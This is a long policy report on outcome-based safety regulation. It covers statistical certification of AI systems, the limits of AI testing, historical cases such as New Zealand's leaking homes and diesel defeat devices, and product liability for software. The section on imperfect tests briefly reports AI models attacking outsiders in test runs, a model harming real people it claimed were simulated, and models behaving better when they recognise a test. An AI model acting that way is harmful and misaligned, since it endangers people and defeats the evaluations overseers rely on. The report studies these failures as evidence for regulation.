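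4. For each altered version, the developer records the system's confidence in its best wrong answer. If these scores follow a bell curve, if necessary after a mathematical adjustment, the curve gives the chance that an alteration will produce a wrong answer.
5. The developer averages these chances over all the images and adds a margin for sampling error. The system passes if the total is no more than δ.

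Unlike simple counting, the fourth step can estimate a failure rate too low to show up in the sample. But the margin in the last step still depends on the number of images. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a formula for how far the average of a random sample is likely to be from the true average. With n images and 99% confidence, the margin is the square root of 2.3/n. A margin of 1% requires 23,000 images, but a margin of one in a billion requires 2.3 billion billion. Checking that many at a million images a second would take about 73,000 years.

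Levy and Perl don't calculate this number for their example, though they call Hoeffding's bounds "notoriously conservative". The braking system is also only a proof of concept, with no measured results. The procedure might still be useful where an authority could accept a failure rate of, say, one in a hundred.

The certificate doesn't cover conditions outside ε or deliberate attacks, and random sampling can miss a narrow set of inputs on which the system fails badly. The developer starts with images that the system gets right, so the result also excludes pedestrians the system misses in the original images.

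Language models are a particular problem because the guarantee requires scores that follow a bell curve, and theirs often don't. In one experiment with typing errors, the estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of the true figures. That is accurate for a failure rate of about 6%, the rate in that experiment, but far too imprecise to check a rate of one in a billion. Levy and Perl list the governance of general-purpose models as an open problem.

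El Filali and Bedar also argue that regulators now require evaluation without defining it technically, citing the EU's AI Act among other examples. But they see this as deliberate restraint. Evaluation methods depend on how a system is built and change quickly, so a detailed legal test would soon be out of date.

The better approach probably depends on the system. A braking camera has one job, and everybody can agree on what counts as a failure, so an authority could reasonably set a threshold and a test. For an agent that writes software, runs programs and sends email, somebody would first have to define failure.

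### Three kinds of outcome

People can count crashes per mile. They first have to agree on definitions, such as whether a scratch is a crash, but then more driving gives a better estimate. The formulas above are meant for outcomes like this.

Other outcomes need a judgement in each case. International humanitarian law forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and no instrument measures whether harm is excessive. A tester could show a targeting system 1,000 imaginary attacks, count how often it agreed with a panel of military lawyers, and apply the 3/n formula to that count. But this would measure agreement with the panel, whose members might disagree with each other.

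Human experts are also slow and expensive. El Filali and Bedar consider them the best human judges, but unsuitable for continuous testing. Another AI model can judge cheaply, but it has its own biases. The institute used Opus 5 to classify what each model had done, so even the percentages in the table above depend on an AI model's judgement.

Some catastrophes have never happened, such as a pandemic that somebody starts with an AI model's help. Nobody can run trials of such an event, and it has no past frequency to compare a system with. Levy and Perl see a milder form of the problem in emergency response and urgent medical decisions, where an authority has no accident record from which to derive δ.

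Testers can instead check whether a model can carry out the steps that a catastrophe would require. If it clearly can't do an essential step, it can't cause that catastrophe in that way. If it can do them all, someone has to predict whether it will, in situations that have never occurred. The prediction may be good, but even many trials without a failure can't turn it into a measured failure rate, because there are no real cases to sample.

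### What imperfect tests can still do

A test that can't prove a system is safe can still be useful for showing that it is dangerous. If a model attacks outsiders in 60% of runs, five independent runs have a 99% chance of revealing it. With 300 runs, a tester has a 95% chance of catching a failure that happens in 1% of runs. El Filali and Bedar make a similar case for small, imperfect sets of tests early in development, when changes to a system tend to have large effects.

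Bad behaviour in a test is still evidence when the model says the situation isn't real, and Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat it as important. In the July incident, Mythos 5 stated that the people it was targeting were simulated, but they were real. OpenAI has found models saying that they were in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal, real-world use.

Testing works well for common failures, but 300 runs have only a 0.3% chance of catching a failure that happens once in 100,000 runs. Testing is also unreliable if the model behaves better when it recognises a test. Imperfect tests can therefore support a rule that requires builders to test their systems and fix what they find, but not one that treats a pass as proof that a rare disaster won't happen.

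## How have outcome rules fared in older industries?

Lawmakers have used outcome rules against workplace accidents, acid rain, leaking houses and diesel exhaust, with very different results. The cases differ in how easily people could see and trace the harm, and in what check the law prescribed.

| Case | Could people see the harm and trace it to a firm? | Check that the law prescribed |
|---|---|---|
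| US workers' compensation, from 1911 | Usually, and quickly | None |
| US sulphur dioxide limits, from 1995 | Not without instruments | Continuous monitoring of each plant |
| New Zealand's building code, from 1993 | Often not for years | Nothing compulsory |
| US diesel limits, 1990s to 2015 | Not without instruments | A fixed laboratory test |

### Workers' compensation

In the early twentieth century, an injured American worker who wanted compensation generally had to show that the employer had been negligent, and the employer could avoid liability by showing that the worker had also been careless. Between 1911 and 1921, 43 states switched to workers' compensation, under which employers pay for any injury "arising out of or in the course of" the job, whoever is at fault. The laws set the payments but didn't tell employers how to prevent accidents or what to check. They put a price on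 a bad outcome rather than banning it, since an employer who has an accident and pays has obeyed the law.

Workers' compensation laws greatly raised what employers paid for a death at work. Fishback and Kantor (2000) calculate in *The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation* that the family had previously received about half a year's earnings on average, counting families that got nothing. New Jersey's 1911 law raised this to about two and a half years' earnings, and in Ohio in 1915 only 2.9% of bereaved families received nothing. In terms of the earlier formula, the laws raised both the sanction and q, the chance of having to pay it. Insurers charged dangerous employers more, and in coal mining they inspected the mines or reviewed accident records to set the premium, although the law hadn't said how to check.

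Viscusi and Moore (1989), in *Promoting Safety Through Workers' Compensation*, estimated that the rate of deaths at work would rise by more than 20% if workers' compensation didn't exist. They combined a 1982 survey of American households with new federal data on workplace deaths, and looked at how death rates varied with benefits. Higher benefits could raise or lower the death rate, because they give employers a reason to be more careful and workers a reason to be less careful. The effect on employers seemed to be at least as strong as the effect on workers.

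That is a large effect, but the design has weaknesses. States with generous benefits may have had safer workplaces for other reasons, and data from a single year can't easily rule this out. The 20% figure also depends on estimating what would happen without a compensation law, when every state had one by 1982. Without those laws, injured workers would presumably have gone back to suing. Federal inspectors were also enforcing safety rules by then, so the estimate covers the effect of adding compensation to prescribed checks rather than replacing them with it.

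Studies of the original switch avoid some of these problems, but their results are mixed. Fishback and Kantor describe work by Chelius, who found that workers' compensation laws reduced deaths from machinery in 26 states between 1900 and 1940, after controlling for state safety regulations. When Buffum reanalysed the same data, some versions of the analysis showed a smaller effect that could have been due to chance. In coal mining, Fishback found that workers' compensation was associated with a 28% increase in the death rate, using data from 23 states.

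Better reporting might explain some of that increase, but Fishback and Kantor also suggest that compensation led miners to take more risks. Mines paid many miners by the ton, so a miner could earn more by finishing a load before propping up the roof. Under the old law he risked getting nothing if the roof fell on him, but under the new one he or his family would be paid. To stop him, the mine would have needed many more supervisors, since visiting 60 men underground took a day. A factory foreman could see 60 men in two hours, and a guard on a blade was cheap. People saw the extra deaths in the mines, traced them and made the employers pay, but mine owners apparently found paying cheaper than preventing the deaths.

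Employers can also lower their premiums without reducing the danger. Makowsky and Bacon (2023) find evidence that firms widely do this by classifying workers under safer job titles. Diseases that develop slowly are harder to price than accidents, and *OSHA's Role in Promoting Occupational Safety and Health* recommends aiming government inspections at workplaces where dangers are hard to monitor.

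### Sulphur dioxide from power plants

Sulphur dioxide from coal-burning power plants causes acid rain, often far downwind. Someone whose lake turns acidic can't tell which plant was responsible, so liability is unlikely to work.

Under the Acid Rain Program, which Congress created in 1990, a plant needs one allowance for each ton of sulphur dioxide it emits. The regulation, as reproduced by the compliance publisher J. J. Keller, requires the plant's allowances at the end of the year to be "not less than the unit's total sulfur dioxide emissions". The plant can comply by cleaning its exhaust, burning coal with less sulphur or buying allowances from another plant.

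The law gives plants much less freedom in how they measure their emissions. A separate set of rules, J. J. Keller's *Part 75* (2025), covers monitoring, recording and reporting. Instruments in the smokestack measure the gas's sulphur dioxide content and flow rate, which together give the tons emitted. Each year the plant must also report whether its monitoring plan still matches how it operates. A plant that runs short of allowances pays an automatic fine, originally $2,000 a ton, many times the price of an allowance in the early years.

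Plants in the programme emitted nearly 16 million tons in 1990 and about 1 million in 2021, and almost all of them have held enough allowances every year. Stricter rules introduced later caused part of this fall, and according to the *Power Sector Programs Progress Report* of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), trends in the power industry also contributed. For example, cheap natural gas has replaced a lot of coal.

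The compliance record is still impressive, because this limit is hard to game. The monitor runs whenever the plant does, so a company can't comply by running cleanly only during a test, although it could tamper with the instruments.

### New Zealand's leaking homes

At the start of 1993, New Zealand moved from prescriptive building rules to an outcome-based code. Its clause on leaks required roofs and outside walls to keep out any water that might cause "undue dampness" or damage the building. Builders could follow officially approved designs or propose their own. The reform was meant to encourage innovation, and it also let private certifiers compete with local councils to approve plans and inspect buildings (Layton, *Regulating the Building Industry*).

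Builders did innovate, and from the mid-1990s a Mediterranean style became popular, with smooth plastered walls, balconies and no eaves. The walls had a sealed outer skin over a timber frame, often with no gap for water to drain. From 1995 the timber was often untreated. New Zealand is wetter than the Mediterranean, and when wind drove rain through a crack, the water stayed inside the wall.

In 2002 the national building regulator appointed an inquiry, whose *Report of the Overview Group on the Weathertightness of Buildings* (Hunn, Bond and Kernohan, 2002) reports evidence of large parts of timber frames rotting away within two years of construction. A repair company's records of 287 homes suggested that about 60% let in too much water, though these homes may not have been typical.

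Councils and certifiers had to be "satisfied on reasonable grounds" that a building met the code, but the law didn't require them to inspect it. Hunn and colleagues found little evidence that inspectors looked inside the walls before the cladding went on. They were told several times that "the market level of inspection fees will not allow it". Some councils also judged their staff by how quickly they issued consents.

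The code's supporting documents named a standard weathertightness test as one way to show compliance, but nobody had to use it. Councils and certifiers relied instead on appraisals, which are technical opinions about a product. The country's main building research organisation, BRANZ, had appraised about 26 cladding systems, and the inquiry knew of no specific testing of whether water got through the walls.

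Each party could blame another. According to the inquiry's critics of the system, appraisals relied heavily on the suppliers' own literature, and councils and certifiers accepted the appraisals without question. The certificates guaranteed compliance only with proper building design and proper installation and maintenance of the product. A 2009 government review, summarised by Layton, found that many designers thought meeting the code was the builder's job, while builders thought it was the council's. Home buyers assumed that the professionals were protecting them. *Regulatory regimes and accountability* (May, 2007) finds similar gaps in accountability under flexible rules for food safety and nuclear plants.

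The threat of lawsuits didn't fill these gaps. Many of the firms responsible had gone into liquidation or disappeared by the time owners sued, so councils were often the only ones left to pay. The inquiry was concerned that directors could liquidate a company to avoid being sued, as quoted by the journalist Andrew Laxon. Most cases seem to have ended in private settlements, many of them confidential, so other builders didn't learn what had gone wrong. The regulator didn't tell even the responsible minister about the problem until April 2002, according to Scoop's *Government strengthens BIA, welcomes Hunn report*.

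The walls hid the damage so well that an early estimate of the cost was much lower than a later one. Hunn and colleagues guessed that half of the apartments with this type of cladding needed repairs, at NZ$20,000 each. That came to between NZ$120 million and NZ$240 million for a decade of building, and some people told them this was too high. In 2009 the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated NZ$11.3 billion for 42,000 homes of all kinds, or about NZ$270,000 each, including legal and other costs. It thought the number of affected homes could be between 22,000 and 89,000.

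*Weathertight buildings* (Zuccollo and Hensen, 2012) notes that many people see the episode as a "canonical example of how not to implement performance-based regulation". But Layton points out that NZ$11.3 billion isn't the net cost of the reform, because some homes would have leaked under the old rules and the reform also had benefits. He thinks the reform could conceivably have done more good than harm.

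The code can't fully explain the leaks, because similar buildings also leaked in Vancouver and North Carolina. In New Zealand, companies that built many houses to familiar designs generally avoided the problem. The outcome rule seems to have been adequate for houses that builders already knew how to keep dry, but much less so for new designs that nobody had to test.

Good Returns' *Building Act Sound* (2002) reports that Hunn and colleagues recommended more detailed approved designs and test methods within the existing system, and that the last part of their report found the law fundamentally sound. Parliament passed a new Building Act in 2004 that made councils prove their competence to an outside body. But BRANZ (2020) reports that homes less than ten years old were still leaking.

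### Diesel engines

The rules on diesel exhaust set both a numerical limit and a test. In the 1990s, Coglianese explains, American regulators measured a heavy truck engine's emissions in a laboratory at more than a dozen combinations of speed and torque, then averaged the results.

*EPA's Regulation of Heavy-Duty Diesel Engines* (2004) describes how emissions limits pushed manufacturers towards electronic engine controls, which almost every new truck had by 1994. But the same electronics let manufacturers concentrate on low emissions in the conditions the test covered and on saving fuel everywhere else. After a truck had been on the highway for a while, its computer allegedly adjusted the engine in a way that raised nitrogen oxide emissions.

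Seven manufacturers sold 1.3 million of these engines, which emitted up to three times the permitted level, according to EPA's *Caterpillar, Inc. Diesel Engines Settlement*. In 1998 they agreed to spend more than $1 billion, including $83.4 million in penalties. The engines had released over a million extra tons of nitrogen oxides, which Coglianese and Nash say may have contributed to more than 4,100 early deaths.

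The engines had to pass the test, but the law also banned "defeat devices", which the EPA settlement with Volvo defines as controls that make the emissions system less effective in conditions drivers can reasonably expect in normal use. The exceptions included conditions that the test substantially covered and controls needed to protect the engine from damage. So regulators had a precise test for the laboratory but a much vaguer rule for the road. The manufacturers settled without admitting that they had broken the rule on defeat devices.

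The fixed test misled regulators too. EPA's air pollution model relied on emissions tests run under a limited set of conditions, so it overestimated how well trucks controlled nitrogen oxides. A regulator who checked the model against those tests would not have found the error.

Volkswagen then did much the same with cars. On the road, its engines emitted up to about 40 times the limit. Cleaner driving would have had drawbacks. AEI, an American think tank, explains that one available technology, a nitrogen oxide trap, uses diesel fuel that doesn't help move the car, which reduces fuel economy and performance. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the excess emissions by driving cars fitted with portable instruments.

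*The Law of the Test* (Coglianese and Nash, 2017) argues that flexible rules can invite firms to pass the test while defeating its purpose. It also argues that EPA could have anticipated Volkswagen's cheating because of the truck case. But EPA had responded to that case. Volvo's settlement set limits under a European test as well as the federal one, and EPA's *Control of Emissions of Air Pollution From New Motor Vehicles* (2005) introduced testing of heavy diesel engines in use. That rule didn't cover Volkswagen's cars, however.

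### Comparing the cases

We can't tell from four cases how often outcome rules succeed, especially since the cases were chosen for their differences. Failures also lead to inquiries, so rules that work may go unstudied. The cases come from different decades and two countries, and involve different penalties and kinds of firm.

With that caution, workers' compensation and the New Zealand code are worth comparing because both left employers or builders to decide how to prevent harm. An injured worker usually knows about the injury the same day and knows whose factory it happened in, and an insurer can use last year's injuries to set next year's premium. A leak may take years to show, and by then the builder may no longer exist. *Weathertight Buildings and Performance Based Regulation* describes how insurance and liability law failed to identify and price the main causes of the leaks. Firms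 can become more careful without a prescribed check when harm is visible and they have to pay for it, at least if the precautions are cheap enough, which they may not have been in the coal mines.

Comparisons within a single case are probably better evidence, because more stays the same. New Zealand's building inspectors enforced one clause on structural strength and another on water. The structural clause came with detailed designs and criteria, and Hunn and colleagues heard that checking shifted towards it and similar clauses because the water clause was too vague to administer. The truck engines' computer controlled emissions under test conditions and let them rise elsewhere. In both cases people put their effort where there was a definite check, so prescribing a check for only part of a problem may draw attention away from the rest.

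The sulphur dioxide and diesel rules are the closest match, because in both cases the same agency enforced numerical limits on invisible gases and prescribed how to measure them. Power plants had to count everything they emitted, whereas engine makers had to pass a test whose conditions they knew in advance. The rules differed partly because it's easier to keep an instrument on a smokestack than on each of 1.3 million truck engines.

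## Does product liability make manufacturers test their products?

Product liability makes a manufacturer pay when a defect in its product hurts somebody, but it generally leaves the manufacturer to decide how to look for defects. American law recognises three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a fault in one unit, such as a missing bolt, and a warning defect is a failure to tell users about a danger. A design defect is a fault in the plan, so every unit has it. An inspector can find a missing bolt by comparing the product with the drawings, but that comparison can't reveal a fault in the drawings, so the design has to be tested.

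### From an injury to a new design

*The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) gives the example of a lawnmower whose blades can throw stones. A shield would stop the stones, but buyers may not realise they need one, and regulators may not have thought of requiring it.

Suppose a stone hits the mower's owner in the eye. To win a lawsuit, the owner has to prove that the mower was defective and that the defect caused the injury. The owner's lawyers can demand the company's internal documents, which might include an engineer's memo about stones or an old test result. If the company loses or settles, it pays damages, or its insurer pays them and raises the next year's premium. Once claims and premiums cost more than shields, the company has a reason to fit shields. A company that anticipated these costs would have tested for flying stones before it sold the first mower.

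The process can fail at any step. Polinsky and Shavell point out that a court may miss the value of a shield, as buyers and regulators did, because nobody knows how many injuries it would prevent. The process is also slow. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, found that mass lawsuits over medical devices take about seven years. American federal courts group most of these suits for pretrial work, and about 96% of the grouped cases are dismissed or settled at that stage, so the company's engineers seldom get a verdict on what was wrong with the design.

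### Two tests of a defective design

Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in a foreseeable way. A toaster that catches fire while making toast fails this test, and a jury can decide that without expert testimony.

But ordinary consumers don't know how well a car's wheel should hold up in a particular collision. For such questions, courts weigh risk against utility. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential 1998 summary of American law, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks at a reasonable cost, and leaving it out made the product "not reasonably safe". Suppose one mower in 20,000 will throw a stone that does $500,000 of harm, which is an expected harm of $25 per mower. If a shield that stops every stone costs $10, a mower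 without it is probably defective, but if the shield costs $40, the mower probably isn't.

In 1978 the Supreme Court of California let injured people win under either the consumer-expectations test or the risk-utility test. Under the risk-utility test, once they had shown that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer had to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. In 1994 the court required the risk-utility test whenever a jury needs experts to decide whether a product is defective, according to *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* (Goldberg and Zipursky, 2010).

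A manufacturer can't be confident of passing either legal test without doing some product testing. To meet consumers' expectations, it has to know how the product behaves in all the ways people are likely to use it, including some that the instructions forbid. To defend a design on risk and utility, it has to know how often that design fails and how often the rejected designs would have failed. But neither legal test specifies how many mowers to try, what ground to try them on, or how many stones are too many.

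Both tests are harder to apply to a new class of product, because consumers haven't had time to form expectations and there may be no rival design to compare it with. Galasso and Luo describe an experiment by the economist Kip Viscusi in which judges preferred older products with well-known hazards to new products with uncertain risks, even when the new ones were safer on average. Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* argues that a bias like this would discourage new products. A manufacturer could respond by testing more to reduce the uncertainty, or it could keep selling the old product.

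### Why meeting a standard is usually not enough

A manufacturer that meets every government standard can still lose in court. The reasoning is that a standard is normally a minimum, and the manufacturer may know about a danger before the regulator does. American juries can usually treat compliance as evidence that a product was safe enough, but they don't have to. Some states give compliance more weight.

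Copying competitors isn't a complete defence. In 1932, a federal appeals court held a tug owner liable after two tugs lost their barges in a storm because their crews had no working radios and missed the weather forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an obvious precaution.

Courts rely on industry standards and expert witnesses to decide what the manufacturer should have done. If a mower injured its owner by throwing a stone, the owner's expert might fit a shield to the same model, drive it over gravel and count the stones that get past. The manufacturer's expert might reply that the shield clogs with wet grass. The two sides are in effect devising a safety test for the mower after the accident.

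A 1999 ruling requires federal judges to make sure that an engineer's evidence is reliable before a jury hears it. The case involved an expert who said he could tell, largely from the look and feel of a burst tyre, that it had been defective. An injured person may therefore have to pay for tests that the manufacturer could have run more cheaply before the sale.

Different juries may hear different experts and reach different answers. Goldberg and Zipursky cite a 1983 study by Eads and Reuter, who interviewed executives of large firms. The study found that product liability influenced the firms' design decisions more than regulation or concern for their reputation did, but often gave them no clear direction.

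In some areas, federal approval protects manufacturers from some lawsuits. In 2008 the US Supreme Court ruled that patients generally can't sue under state law over the design of a medical device that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved after its full review, which requires scientific evidence that the device is safe and effective. Patients can still sue over devices that the FDA cleared by an easier route, which only requires the company to show that its device is equivalent to one already on sale.

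The court applied similar reasoning to pesticide labels in June 2026. It ruled 7 to 2 that federal law bars a claim that Monsanto should have put a cancer warning on its weedkiller Roundup, the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reports. Another law firm, Dechert, notes that the court signalled its analysis also applies to over-the-counter drugs, cosmetics and certain foods, which are covered by similar federal laws. Where such rulings hold, a manufacturer's legal reason to test depends much more on what the regulator requires.

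### Dangers that nobody could have discovered

A manufacturer may argue that nobody could have discovered the danger with the knowledge available at the time. This defence matters most for new products, whose dangers are least understood.

In 1982 the Supreme Court of New Jersey ruled in an asbestos case that manufacturers could be liable for failing to warn of a danger even if it had been unknowable. It did so partly because companies would do more safety research if they had to pay for the hazards they failed to discover. Two years later, in a drug case, the court sharply limited that ruling, though it made the manufacturer prove that the information hadn't been available. Most American courts now accept some version of the defence that a danger was unknowable. European law has included such a defence since 1985, although member states may leave it out.

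Supporters of the defence argue that no penalty can make a company avoid a danger it had no way of finding. Opponents argue that a court can't easily distinguish a danger nobody could have found from one nobody looked for. If only one company makes a new material, most of what anybody knows about it is what that company chose to find out.

Courts have judged manufacturers partly by what they should have known. In 1973 a US federal appeals court held asbestos manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field, and said they had a duty to test their products in proportion to the danger. The manufacturers had never tested the products' effects on the workers who installed them. European law also considers the most advanced knowledge anywhere, provided the manufacturer could have obtained it. In a 1997 case, an adviser to the EU's top court suggested that this condition would exclude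 findings published only in Chinese in a local journal in Manchuria.

Under this approach, the defence fails if an existing test would have revealed the danger. If nobody has invented a suitable test, the defence may well succeed. The threat of liability then gives the company little reason to invent one, which is a serious weakness for new classes of systems.

### Evidence that liability changes products

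Polinsky and Shavell (the economist whose models of liability came up earlier) doubt that liability does much to make widely sold products safer when they are already regulated. Companies lose customers when their products hurt people, and regulators watch popular products closely, so liability can only add to the safety these pressures already produce. They rely mainly on studies of three products.

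| Product | Liability | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Light aircraft | Manufacturers' costs rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986 | Fatal accident rate fell more slowly than before |
| Motor vehicles | Varied between 1950 and 1988 | No detectable effect on deaths |
| Vaccine for diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus | Lawsuits rose from 2 a year in 1978–80 to 217 a year in 1985–87 | The vaccine stayed essentially the same |

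They also argue that the system is expensive, with about a dollar spent on legal and administrative expenses for every dollar that reaches a victim. Liability raised the vaccine's price about twentyfold, and over a million fewer preschool children got it.

Goldberg and Zipursky reply that aircraft and vaccines are unusual products. An aircraft manufacturer has to prevent crashes to sell anything, and biology limits how a vaccine can be redesigned. They also point out that the studies measure the effect of moving from negligence to stricter liability, and that none examines a world without liability. The two sides also interpret the same case studies of vehicle safety differently. John Graham, who wrote them, found that liability was never necessary for an improvement but contributed to most improvements.

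In a rejoinder, *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) say that they never proposed abolishing liability for all widely sold products, and that their critics cite no study showing that such liability reduced accidents. That is a fair point, but accident rates change for many reasons, and a modest benefit would be hard to see in national figures. Their argument is also weaker for new systems, because buyers may not understand the risks and regulators may not have standards yet. Polinsky and Shavell themselves think liability is more useful where market forces and regulation are weak.

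In 1994 Congress barred most lawsuits against manufacturers over small aircraft more than 18 years old. In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, Helland and Tabarrok (2008) studied a sample of 20,000 aircraft from 1982 to 2003 and found that accidents became less likely once aircraft passed that age. The drop was about 13.6%, according to Tabarrok's blog post *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (Marginal Revolution, 2013). Owners and pilots who could no longer sue flew less, especially at night, and were more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans.

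Helland and Tabarrok limited their study to aircraft that manufacturers had designed and tested at least 18 years earlier, so that they could isolate the behaviour of owners and pilots. The study therefore wasn't designed to find out whether manufacturers are more careful when people can sue them.

Liability may also have kept old aircraft in use. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, attribute a 90% fall in sales of new light aircraft to the rise in liability costs between 1976 and 1986. They estimate that the ageing fleet then raised the accident rate by 25–35% during 1981–2000. Even if lawsuits made manufacturers test new models more thoroughly, few people were buying them.

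Lawsuits can also reach a company that isn't in a good position to test the product. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) studies what happened after Vitek, the leading manufacturer of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990. Patients with failed implants sued DuPont, which had supplied one of the materials. Large suppliers like DuPont had always told device companies that testing the implants wasn't the suppliers' job. Implants were a tiny part of these suppliers' business, so many stopped supplying the industry instead of starting to test.

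Patents for other kinds of implants then fell by 36% compared with patents for other medical devices. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers that don't help to design or make the implants, and implant patents gradually recovered four to five years later. In a version of the judgment-proof problem, patients had sued a solvent supplier because the company that should have done the testing couldn't pay.

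The best evidence on companies that do design the product comes from Galasso and Luo's larger study, which covers 45 leading medical device firms from 1995 to 2020. While a firm was facing a mass lawsuit over one type of device, it was about 40% less likely to apply to sell a new device of that type. Competitors that nobody had sued also slowed down, by about half as much.

The devices that firms did introduce during and after the lawsuits seem to have been safer, since a smaller share of their reported problems involved injury or death. Galasso and Luo didn't know how many patients used each device, so they couldn't calculate how often it did harm. But the share of firms' patents that dealt with safety rose during the lawsuits. This suggests that liability leads to safety research, though only after people have been hurt.

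There is less evidence on whether liability leads firms to do research before anybody sues. Viscusi and Moore found in 1993 that large American firms with higher liability insurance costs spent more on research and development. Liability may have led them to do more research, or firms that do a lot of research may make riskier products, which cost more to insure.

### The incentive not to know

A company's own tests can become evidence against it. In 1978 a California jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish rather than compensate, to a teenager who had been badly burned in a Ford Pinto. The jury had heard that Ford's crash tests showed the car's fuel system was weak. The judge cut the award to $3.5 million, but a lawyer could still conclude that a company shouldn't run a test unless it is ready to act on the result.

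Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that its new product has a hidden danger. The danger would cause $300 million of harm, but only a third of victims would win compensation, so the company would pay $100 million. If it had known about the danger and sold the product anyway, it would pay another $200 million in punitive damages. For $1 million, the company can run a test that is certain to reveal the danger if it exists. The table gives the company's average costs if it fixes any danger it finds.

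| Cost of a fix | Who pays punitive damages | Without the test | With the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 million | Companies that knew | $10 million | $4 million |
| $150 million | Companies that knew | $10 million | $16 million |
| $150 million | Companies that knew or didn't test | $30 million | $16 million |

When the fix is cheap, the company tests despite the risk of creating evidence against itself. In the middle row it doesn't test, because a bad result would force it to choose between a $150 million fix and $300 million in damages, while without the test it would pay at most $100 million. Skipping the test is bad for everyone else, since the test and the fix would cost $16 million on average and prevent $30 million of harm. In the last row, courts punish ignorance as heavily as knowledge, so the company runs the test. Liability therefore discourages testing mainly when fixes are expensive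 and courts are more lenient towards companies that didn't test.

Actual courts fall between the last two rows. The 1973 asbestos ruling made failure to test part of the case against a manufacturer, and a jury may award punitive damages against a company that suspected a danger and deliberately avoided investigating it. But many American courts don't accept failure to test as a separate claim. The injured person still has to prove a defective design or warning, and often has to show what the missing test would have revealed.

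Insurers give manufacturers a reason to test when they charge more for untested products, because a company that doesn't test then pays for it before any accident. Some states, including California and New York, also bar companies from insuring against punitive damages, so companies have to pay those themselves.

Fear of creating evidence does seem to affect redesigns. In some states, lawyers can use a change in a product's design to argue that the old design was defective, and legal advisers tell firms to think carefully before redesigning during a lawsuit. Galasso and Luo found that the number of new devices recovered only after a lawsuit ended, however long it had lasted. If firms had only needed time to develop safer devices, they would probably have begun introducing them during the longer lawsuits.

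Firms also have a reason to keep bad news private. Between 1999 and 2019, the FDA kept 5.8 million reports of medical device problems out of its public database because manufacturers had submitted them in a summary format. Galasso and Luo found that public reports made lawsuits more likely but hidden ones didn't. However, people in the industry told them that firms didn't commonly use the summary format to hide serious incidents, and the data were consistent with this. The law also required firms to report these problems, so the findings are weak evidence about tests that firms are free to skip.

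On this evidence, the fear of lawsuits delays redesigns, but it doesn't seem to stop safety research once a danger is public. Finding out whether it prevents tests before a product goes on sale would require counting those tests before and after a change in liability. The Supreme Court's 2008 ruling on medical devices allows such a comparison, because it ended most lawsuits over the design of devices that had passed full FDA review but not over the design of other devices. Makers of the protected devices should have cut back on testing that the FDA didn't require if liability makes firms test, and done more of it if liability mostly makes firms afraid that their own records will be used against them. Galasso and Luo used the ruling to study lawsuits and new products, but they didn't count tests.

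## Does product liability still work when the product is software or AI?

A lawnmower is plainly a product, but courts have long disagreed about whether a computer program is one. If a program counts as a service or as writing, a person it injures usually has to prove somebody was careless, which is often harder than proving a product was defective. The EU has now mostly settled the question by statute, while American judges are deciding it case by case.

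### Software under the EU directive

The European Union's Directive 2024/2853 makes manufacturers liable for defects in their products, including software, even when they are not at fault. Its preamble (*Liability for defective products*, 2024) states that software counts whether it runs on the buyer's device or in the cloud, and that the developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. Free, open-source software supplied outside a business is exempt, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects.

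Information isn't a product. In 2021, under the old directive, the EU's top court ruled that a newspaper was not a defective product even though its column told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A chatbot that gave the same advice would be harder to classify, because the advice is information but the chatbot is software.

In deciding whether a product is as safe as the public at large is entitled to expect, courts must consider all the circumstances. Several of those listed in the directive matter especially for AI:

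- **Learning.** Courts consider the effect of any ability to learn or acquire new features after release. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.
- **Foreseeable use.** This includes some misuse, such as the predictable behaviour of children. A manufacturer can't make a defective product safe just by listing everything that might go wrong.
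- **Control.** A manufacturer that can still send out updates still controls the product, so courts can judge its safety at a later date than the day it went on sale.
- **Safety requirements.** Courts take account of the relevant product safety rules, including those on cybersecurity.

This is still an outcome rule, with no test for a developer to run.

### Evidence and presumptions

An injured person who makes a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to hand over relevant evidence. The court must keep the disclosure proportionate and can protect trade secrets. This is a big change in countries where the parties to a lawsuit rarely see each other's files. The law firm Reed Smith's briefing *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns companies that many EU countries don't protect the advice of in-house lawyers from disclosure.

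A company may have to compile its existing evidence into a new document, but its duty to disclose covers only evidence it has. If it never tested how its chatbot responds to a suicidal teenager, it has no test results to disclose.

The injured person must normally prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. In five situations, the court presumes part of this unless the company proves otherwise.

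| What the injured person can show | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company failed to disclose relevant evidence when required | The product was defective |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and such defects typically cause such damage | The defect caused the damage |
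| Proof is excessively difficult, for example because of technical complexity, but a defect or a causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The second row connects liability to prescribed checks. Suppose a law required robot lawnmowers to stop their blades within one second of being lifted. If a mower cut a child who had picked it up, the family's expert could lift the same model and time the blades. If they took three seconds to stop, the court would presume a defect.

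But if the law said only that robot mowers must be safe, the family would have to prove that the mower was unsafe to show that it broke the law. That is more or less what the presumption was supposed to save them from proving, so a vague requirement gives them very little help.

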